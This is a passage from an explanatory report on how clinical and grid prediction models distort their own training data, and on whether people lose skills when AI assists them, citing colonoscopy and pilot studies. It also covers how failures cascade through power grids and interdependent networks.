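Hospitals retrain models because populations and treatments change, and a model built on old records slowly loses accuracy. But retraining the sepsis alarm on the ward's new records would undo its benefit. The new model estimates a 20% risk for the high-risk patients, which is below the threshold, so the alarm doesn't go off. Doctors stop treating early, and 40 patients have low blood pressure again. Retraining on the records from this period brings the alarm back, and the cycle repeats for as long as the threshold is fixed.

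Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence on outcomes is limited enough. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls this assumption "patently false in practice" and instead looks for stable mixtures, in which one of several models is picked at random.

A risk score that stays the same when the model is retrained may still be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat more strongly the higher the score. Retraining could settle at a score of 30%. Doctors would then give moderate treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%, so the prediction is right but the patient gets less treatment than a 50%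 risk would justify.

Retraining a self-fulfilling model entrenches the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. Even if ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would never find out.

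### How large the effects are

Balcarcel and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases and report no measurements. The best-known numbers come from an earlier simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They used the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's warnings. They set a model that predicts death to flag 90% of the patients who died, and tracked its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, specificity fell by between 9% and 39%, so the model raised more false alarms.

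Models also made one another less accurate. A model that predicted death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after a model that predicted kidney injury was already in use, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Hospitals will miss this side effect if they test their models one at a time.

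The ranges are wide because the researchers varied how often doctors follow a warning and how well the treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance, as Vaid and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital about to install a model can therefore identify the effect with some confidence but can't usefully estimate its size.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. As doctors prevented more of the events it predicted, its measured accuracy fell sharply. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alarms that appeared correct was about 65% below its true value, so an alarm that would be right half the time without intervention would appear right about 18% of the time.

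*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two non-randomised studies of sepsis alarms used on real wards. In one, the adjusted death rate in hospital was 18.7% lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not respond promptly. Staff may respond fastest to patients who are obviously ill, or on well-staffed shifts, so the review rates that study at serious risk of bias. The other study found that deaths fell by 17% after an alarm was introduced, after adjusting for the mix of patients, the season and the existing trend. If the alarm caused that fall, a hospital that tested a previously accurate mortality model on patients treated after the alarm was introduced would count about 83 deaths for every 100 predicted, and might conclude that the model overestimates the risk of death.

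Other tools barely change outcomes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomised trial of an AI tool that finds weak hearts from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In the trial, 4.3% of patients died with the tool and 4.5% without it, a difference well within chance. A tool with so little influence also does little to distort its own records. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that models in live use at two German hospitals had an average AUC only 0.6 percentage points lower than on past records. This is reassuring, but the drop would be just as small if doctors seldom changed a treatment because of a score.

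The closest evidence on self-fulfilling predictions concerns human judgement. When doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that nobody can learn from the mistaken predictions because nothing reveals that they were wrong. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 people who were comatose after cardiac arrest, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts reviewed those deaths and thought that 913 of the patients (64%) had some chance of recovery.

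"Some chance" may mean a very small chance, and the experts could not observe what would have happened. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports contrary evidence from a centre that kept some patients on life support despite poor test results and found no unexpected late recoveries. Its doctors usually waited at least seven days before deciding, so they may have made fewer mistakes than doctors at hospitals that decide sooner. A model trained on hospital records would treat all the deaths alike, including any that a hasty prognosis caused.

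### Trials, held-out patients and causal corrections

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps is to assign it at random. In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers randomly choose which wards or doctors get the model, then compare patients' outcomes rather than the scores' accuracy. At the cancer centre, such a trial would have revealed the extra deaths that the AUC did not reflect. But trials are expensive and can take years, and by the end the patients, treatments or model may have changed enough to require another one.

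A *held-out set* provides retraining data that the model's score has not affected. The hospital withholds the score, but not treatment, from a random group of patients and retrains the model only on them. Relying partly on synthetic data, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size of this group for a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 35 more cases of pre-eclampsia in this group than if the women's doctors had seen the score. Under their simplest assumptions, four times as many patients require a held-out set only twice as large.

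Proponents of hold-out sets, groups of patients whose risk scores are withheld from their doctors, argue that refusing to hold anyone out is often less ethical, because the inaccuracy then spreads to every patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea but describes its ethical problems. Selecting patients at random without consent gives representative data but conflicts with doctors' duty to use an accurate score when they have one. Selecting whole hospitals makes a patient's care depend on where they live. Volunteers can consent, but they differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work poorly for everyone else. If withholding a score could do serious harm, even consent may not justify it. Withholding a ten-year heart-risk score therefore seems easier to defend than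 withholding an alarm about the next six hours.

Causal models estimate what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, without withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues propose a version that adds back the events that treatment prevented. On the sepsis ward, the alarm led doctors to treat 100 extra patients. If a separate study shows that treatment prevents 20 events per 100 such patients, then 40 of the 100 alarms would have been right without it, and the apparent loss of accuracy disappears. If treatment really prevents only 10, the true figure is 30, and the correction overstates it by a third. The separate study has to account for every reason why doctors treat some patients and not others, and no test can confirm that it has. Chislett and colleagues add that British records often do not show what a doctor did in response to a score.

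*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests an easier remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That requires a list of the patients whose care a model affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to keep one. Such a list would help with any of these remedies, but it can't replace a held-out group, because doctors who saw a high score and still did nothing usually had a reason, so their patients are not typical.

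### Feedback in power grids

A demand forecast for a power grid changes the demand it predicts only if the people or machines that use electricity respond to it. Balcarcel and colleagues contrast a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the rain, with a forecast that oil will cost more next week, which can make people buy at once and push the price up. Tomorrow's demand forecast, like the rain forecast, has no effect on what it predicts for a household on a fixed tariff. The grid operator schedules more power stations in response, but the household uses electricity when it would have anyway.

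Electricity forecasts have the same problem as the sepsis alarm when the operator uses them to reduce demand. Suppose the operator expects a peak of 50 gigawatts, has 49 available, and pays factories to cut their use by 2. The meters then show 48. A model retrained on that figure will forecast too little demand for the next such evening, and the operator may not call the factories in time. This error is easier to correct than the one in the sepsis case, because the operator knows roughly how much it paid the factories to cut and can add that back. The operator has no such figure after a public appeal to save power.

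Flexible demand could strengthen the feedback. If thousands of electric cars charge in the hour with the lowest forecast price, that hour can become a new peak. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026), a research agenda, calls the analysis of series that respond to their own forecasts *reflexive*. How far a grid's demand behaves this way depends on how much of the load responds to prices or instructions, which an operator can measure.

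At a utility, maintenance models probably change the outcomes they predict more than other models do. If an engineer replaces a pump because a model predicts it will fail, the records show a warning with no breakdown. But the engineer can take the old pump apart, or run it on a test bench until it breaks, to find out whether the warning was right.

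## Whether people lose skills when AI assists them

*Deskilling* is a decline in what people can do unaided after they have worked with an automated aid. It does little harm while the aid works well, but it matters when the aid is down or makes a mistake that somebody has to notice.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of deskilling comes from a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), in a tribute that borrows the title of Bainbridge's paper, recalls that managers, designers and regulators reacted to the accident by calling for the removal of human operators, and with them human error. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operator with a harder job:

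1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator therefore gets less practice at running the process.
3. Skills get worse without practice.
4. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, and at that moment needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect both physical and mental skills to fade. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and they build it only by acting and seeing what happens. An operator who has been controlling the process also has a current picture of it in mind. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form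 that picture, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do so.

Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand, so the plant relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise on a real fault.

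The argument depends on conditions that vary between workplaces. If a plant can shut itself down safely, nobody has to take over by hand. If alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice during normal work. Bainbridge also described an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no manager was present. The argument doesn't include a rate at which skills fade, so a hospital can't use it to predict whether a problem will appear after three months or after twenty years.

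### Over-reliance and skills never learned

Many discussions of deskilling, the loss of a skill someone once had, mix it with over-reliance on an aid and with never learning the skill at all. For example, some programs draw a box around possible growths during a *colonoscopy*, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A doctor who misses a growth because no box appeared has relied too much on the program while it was on. A doctor who used to find such growths unaided, and no longer does, has lost a skill. A trainee who has always worked with the boxes may never have learned to find growths without them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the terms *never-skilling*, for the trainee's problem, and *mis-skilling*, for learning bad habits from an aid's mistakes.

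To detect over-reliance, researchers give people wrong suggestions and compare their decisions with those of people who had no aid. To measure deskilling, they must test the same people unaided before and after they use the aid. To measure never-skilling, they compare trainees who learned with the aid with those who learned without it.

There is fairly direct evidence that people over-rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which people read mammograms (breast X-rays) much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. People can make such errors the first time they use a tool, without having lost any skill.

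People may also try less hard without losing skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the AI was on. If that habit carries over to a day when the AI is off, the doctor will find fewer growths, but might recover within a week. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, suggest that doctors who leave some of the searching to a program may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the program fails.

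### Pilots and control-room operators

Pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, with no autopilot and no guidance on how to move the controls, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments.

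The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally do. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter misread, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

These results fit Bainbridge's argument. They show a weakness but can't establish a decline, because the pilots took no equivalent test before they began using automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills, while those whose minds drift may lose them. But inattentive pilots might also have made more errors in an older aeroplane with less automation.

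Pilots may also get worse at flying by hand. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged each pilot's deviation from the correct path, so they could detect small losses of skill, whereas Casner and colleagues counted only large errors. But long-haul pilots also make few flights a month, so automation may not be the main cause of the difference.

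People may not notice that their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the US certification standard. If a hospital surveyed its doctors about deskilling, they could overestimate their skills too. EASA, the European aviation regulator, credits automation with making flying safer overall but warns that using it continuously does not maintain manual skills.

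The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a common example of deskilling. The automatic flight system handed control back to the crew after a faulty airspeed reading, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of skill degradation, but the accident report it quotes cites "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". That suggests the crew may never have learned this skill.

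There is less evidence from control rooms. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used an air traffic control simulation with 204 undergraduates to predict how well people perform when they return to manual control. Half of the students had a more automated system. Because the students did not have years of manual practice, an experiment like this can test Bainbridge's point about lacking a current picture of the process, but not whether experienced operators lose their skills. To measure skill loss, a grid company would need to test its own operators, unaided, before and after it installed an AI assistant.

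### The fall in detection in Poland

Colonoscopy is well suited to research on deskilling because doctors already track how well they search. Their measure, the *adenoma detection rate*, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that each percentage-point increase in this rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer.

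Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that introduced a detection program in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the program was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the program arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the program arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

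The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. They found adenomas in 145 of the later patients, but would have found them in about 184 at the earlier rate. The *95% confidence interval* for the fall, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60.

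Several details make deskilling less certain as the explanation:

- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, partway through the later period. The centres filled the free places with patients from the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.
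- The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could explain the fall. But some of the increase replaced screening work, so the doctors were not necessarily twice as busy.
- Five of the doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. These were the women in the group, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.
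- The detection rate *with* the program was 25.3%, which is also below the rate before it arrived. Either the doctors had lost more than the program could restore, or adenomas had become less common among the patients.

Exposure to the program was also short. The study includes only about 40 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, which seems too few to erode a skill that took decades to build, though a doctor's attention could change that quickly. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating".

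If the fall is real, it also affects trials of the programs. In Poland, detection was 2.9 points higher with the program than without it during the same months. A trial that compared only those two groups would show a benefit, even though detection in both was lower than before the program was introduced.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked without a detection program, then with one, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other six had done more than 1,000. With 5,013 examinations, the study is much larger than the Polish one.

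The outcome in the Norwegian study was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Pedersen and colleagues compared the phases using an *odds ratio*. The odds are the chance of finding a growth divided by the chance of not finding one, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The last column below gives each confidence interval as an approximate change in percentage points.

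| Doctors | Before | With AI | After | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) | Changes compatible with the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 5-point fall to 7-point rise |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 5-point fall to 2-point rise |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 4-point fall to 2-point rise |

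The program clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but neither group showed a significant change after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the interval narrowly excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, but not a fall of four or five percentage points, which a hospital would still want to know about. By the standard formula, a study needs about 1,250 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%. The experienced doctors did 1,075 before and 1,045 after, and the inexperienced doctors did 678 and 476.

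The inexperienced doctors' rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because the share of examinations each doctor did changed. In the last phase, three of the seven did between 14 and 25 examinations each, while two who had above-average rates from the start did more than half of the total. The odds ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for differences between doctors.

This comparison does not account for changes in the patients, which could hide a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' patients had a median age of 56 in the first phase and 61 in the last, and older people have more growths. Fewer patients in the last phase had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer detections in this study. The doctors also gained more than a year of experience between the two phases, and they might have improved further without the program.

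### Why the two results may differ

Chance could account for much of the gap. The Polish odds ratio without adjustment for patients was 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.90. This overlaps the interval for experienced Norwegian doctors. A rough test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.08, so a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the true effects were equal. Both studies are compatible with a moderate fall in both countries.

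Pedersen and colleagues point to the timing. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect is a habit of waiting for the program's box to appear, it could be strong while a doctor alternates between working with and without the program, and disappear soon after the doctor stops using it. The last phase for the experienced Norwegian doctors lasted for months, so an early dip could have been too brief to show in the average.

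The two studies also counted different things. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, confirmed in the laboratory, while the Norwegian doctors judged by eye whether a growth reached 5 millimetres. A doctor who searches less carefully may miss mainly the smallest growths, which the Norwegian measure excluded. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so the side effect may be less harmful than the fall in the overall rate implies, but they were too rare in the study to be sure.

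Experience could make doctors either more or less likely to lose skills. The Polish doctors had all done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had well-established skills to lose. But the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with the program than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it. Doctors who dislike a program may ignore it, and are then unlikely to become dependent on it.

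A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using such a program. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may simply have improved with time, and their own study has the same problem. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the program, in random order. Such a trial could also show whether any loss is temporary, if it ended with a long enough unaided period.

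### Other medical specialties

Direct evidence from the rest of medicine is scarce. Of the nine main studies Sánchez appraised for the October 2026 review, only the Polish one tested unaided skill after exposure to AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, reports that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession.

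Breast screening meets the first conditions of Bainbridge's argument. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. Radiologists who read far fewer scans get less practice. If the AI takes over the easy scans, they may also lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like, or they may get better at hard cases because they see more of them. The trial did not test how well radiologists read scans without AI afterwards.

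In another trial in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. The doctors with access apparently made too little use of good advice, so it would have been wrong to predict that they would rely heavily on any accurate tool.

### What a forecaster could have predicted

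Readers of Bainbridge could have predicted this loss of skill decades before hospitals bought detection programs, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of it in 2019. But it was also reasonable to predict the opposite, because a program that points out growths might teach doctors to recognise them. When Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in 2021, they assumed that the program would raise detection from 30% to 35% among both experienced and inexperienced doctors, and they predicted that the improvement would last after they took the program away. The inexperienced doctors improved by more than that while using the program, the experienced doctors did not improve, and neither group showed a lasting improvement.

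Whether a detection program helps a hospital overall depends on how much skill doctors lose and how often they use the program. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which such programs raised the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose that this gain is real and that unaided detection falls by six points, as in Poland. A hospital that uses the program in 90% of examinations gains 7.2 points on average and loses 0.6. If it uses the program in only 40%, it gains 3.2 points and loses 3.6, so it would have done slightly better without the program.

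To find out how much its own doctors' unaided detection changes, a hospital has to measure it before installing the program, because it cannot recover that baseline later. It then has to keep some days without the program, which van de Sande and colleagues already recommend as practice for doctors. The four Polish centres together did 648 unaided examinations in about three months. At that pace, they would need about six months of days without the program to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall.

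## How one failure spreads through connected systems

A doctor who has lost some skill harms patients one at a time, but some failures spread from one part of a system to the next. When a power station disconnects or a laboratory computer stops, the change can push the next part past its limit. Sociologists and engineers have disagreed for forty years about whether good management can prevent the worst of these cascades and how much anyone can know about them in advance.

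### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. He had studied Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

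Perrow classified systems on two dimensions. *Interactive complexity* is how much parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The opposite of a complex system is a *linear* one, such as an assembly line, where a fault at one station holds up the next and the cause is easy to see. *Coupling* is how quickly and unavoidably a change in one part affects the others. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because the reaction continues while operators look for a fault. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so one professor's illness disrupts very little.

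A power grid is tightly coupled, since a disturbance crosses it in seconds and operators can store little electricity. Perrow's chart put grids on the linear side, with dams and railways. A hospital ward is more complex. A heart drug can harm the kidneys, which changes the safe dose of a drug that another team prescribed. But most of a ward's work is loosely coupled, because a discharge can wait until the afternoon and a nurse who doubts a prescription can call the pharmacy. Intensive care has less slack. AI could tighten the coupling elsewhere in the hospital too, if a drafted note goes straight into a billing program and a risk score before anyone reviews it.

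Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because they need contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling requires drilled, centralised responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company. When work on a carrier gets busy, authority moves to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and report their own mistakes. This work became the basis of *high-reliability theory*, the view that such habits can keep even complex, tightly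 coupled systems safe.

A good record over a few decades does not refute Perrow's theory. If 100 grids each ran for 30 years without a system-wide accident, the data would still be compatible with one accident per grid every thousand years. Both sides can also explain any outcome. Perrow's followers can say after a quiet decade that an accident is still to come, and high-reliability theorists can blame an accident on slipping standards.

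To test high-reliability theory against Perrow's theory fairly, researchers would need to rate each system's complexity and coupling, and each organisation's habits, before looking at the accidents. If high-reliability theory is right, plants with the same technology but better habits should have far fewer accidents in which several faults combine. If Perrow is right, better habits should mainly prevent simple failures, and accidents with combined faults should become rarer only when engineers simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Near misses are common enough to count, but well-run organisations report more of them, so researchers would need to find them in instrument logs instead of reports.

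Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) comes closest to such a test. Sagan examined close calls with American nuclear weapons, which were managed with the discipline, money and backups that high-reliability theorists recommend. He found many close calls, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better. But he had no badly run arsenal for comparison, so the study cannot show how many more close calls there would have been without that discipline.

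Neither theory gives a probability. A utility can use Perrow's theory to see which kind of system to worry about, but this falls short of the first grade of prediction because the theory does not identify the mechanism.

### The simplest model of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *r* failures in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total, including the initial failure, is

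1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Mathematicians call a process in which each failure can trigger more failures a *branching process*. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies this model to power grids and notes that the model does not directly represent any of the physics.

For the last two columns below, we also assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

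| r | Expected total failures | Cascades that stop at the initial failure | Cascades with more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 4% |

If a forecaster puts *r* at 0.90 when it is really 0.95, the estimate is about 5% too low, but the forecast of the total is half what it should be. The difference is hard to notice in everyday experience, because the share of failures that cause no others falls only from 45% to 39% between the top and bottom rows, while the expected total quadruples. To estimate an *r* of 0.9 to within 0.04 either way, an operator would need records of about 2,200 failures and what each one caused, which a hospital that has just installed an AI tool does not have.

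The formula depends on strong assumptions. Every failure, early or late, must cause the same number of others on average. Failures must act separately, so that two together do no more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. There must always be plenty of parts left to fail, and nothing outside the system may cause several failures at once. The formula does not apply if *r* is 1 or more, because the expected total is then no longer finite.

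Some of these assumptions don't hold for real outages. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It treated a gap of an hour as the end of a cascade and a gap of more than a minute as the start of a new round. Only 16% of the resulting 6,687 cascades went past the first round, but the paper's counts imply that each later round had a 55% chance of leading to another.

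A constant *r* would not easily produce that jump. The early outages may have weakened the grid and made later ones more likely. Alternatively, storms may have caused many of the long sequences by bringing down one line after another, without any outage causing the next. That would be a common-mode failure, which grouping outages by time cannot distinguish from a cascade.

### Why the average blackout is a poor guide

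Blackout sizes have a *heavy tail*, which means very large blackouts are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites evidence of this from large blackouts in North America.

Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, measured the tail at five US utilities. They estimated the cost of each outage event from the hours that customers went without power, and divided it by the number of customers the utility serves. Above some threshold *c*₀, the chance that an event costs more than *c* roughly followed a *power law*:

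P(cost > c) = (c/c₀)^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. At one utility α was 0.75, so events that cost ten times as much were only 5.6 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in cost therefore adds more to the expected cost than the step below it. If α is 1 or less and nothing limits the cost of an event, the average cost is infinite. Estimates of α ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 at four of the utilities. The estimate for the fifth, which is mostly urban, was 1.47.

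Real costs have a limit, so Ahmad and Dobson repeated the calculation with costs capped at that of a total blackout lasting a month. The average was then finite but still almost impossible to estimate. The utility with an α of 0.75 had 384 large events in 11 years, and the standard error of their mean cost was slightly larger than the mean itself. The average of the logarithm of the cost had a standard error of only 3%. The utility would need at least a hundred times as many events, or more than a thousand years of records, to estimate the ordinary average that precisely.

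A forecaster can therefore estimate how often events will exceed a given cost within the range already observed, but not the average cost of a large event. Extrapolating beyond that range is uncertain, but *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues that ignoring larger events would be worse, since the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

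A heavy tail can have causes other than cascades. The large events in Ahmad and Dobson's data came from extreme weather hitting local networks. But a branching process also produces power-law sizes as *r* approaches 1. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) discusses a conjecture that grids naturally move towards that point. One explanation is that companies load their lines more heavily after quiet years and add capacity after blackouts. If so, an AI tool that lets operators run lines closer to their limits could save money every day without lowering the risk of a large blackout.

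### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations rely on communications networks for control, and those networks need electricity from the stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models this dependence, using a 2003 blackout in Italy as an example. The model pairs each node, or point, in one network with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some power nodes disables their communications partners, which can cut other communications nodes off from the largest cluster. Those failures disable more power nodes, and so on.

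Two dependent networks fail after losing far fewer nodes than a single network would, and they fail abruptly. A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large but shrinking connected cluster until about 75% of its nodes are removed. When two such networks depend on each other, removing just under 39% of the nodes in one still leaves about 31% of nodes working in a connected cluster. Removing slightly more leaves essentially none, a collapse that an operator watching the cluster shrink would not expect.

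The result is mathematically sound, but critics doubt that real infrastructure behaves like the model. Buldyrev, Roni Parshani and Shlomo Havlin soon showed that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on a node in the other network. Many substations keep running when they lose communications, and many telephone exchanges have batteries for power cuts.

Failures on a grid can also skip neighbouring lines, because the current shifts to all the remaining lines. In Dobson and colleagues' records, 60% of the steps from one round of failures to the next went beyond the same line and its neighbours, and half covered more than 100 miles of line. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues added the physics of power flow, and communications that help operators to control the grid. Linking the power and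 communication networks more closely made the grid less vulnerable in all but their most extreme case.

A forecaster can't tell from a map of connections alone whether adding another connection will help. That depends on whether the link carries useful control signals or only makes one network depend on the other working.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026.

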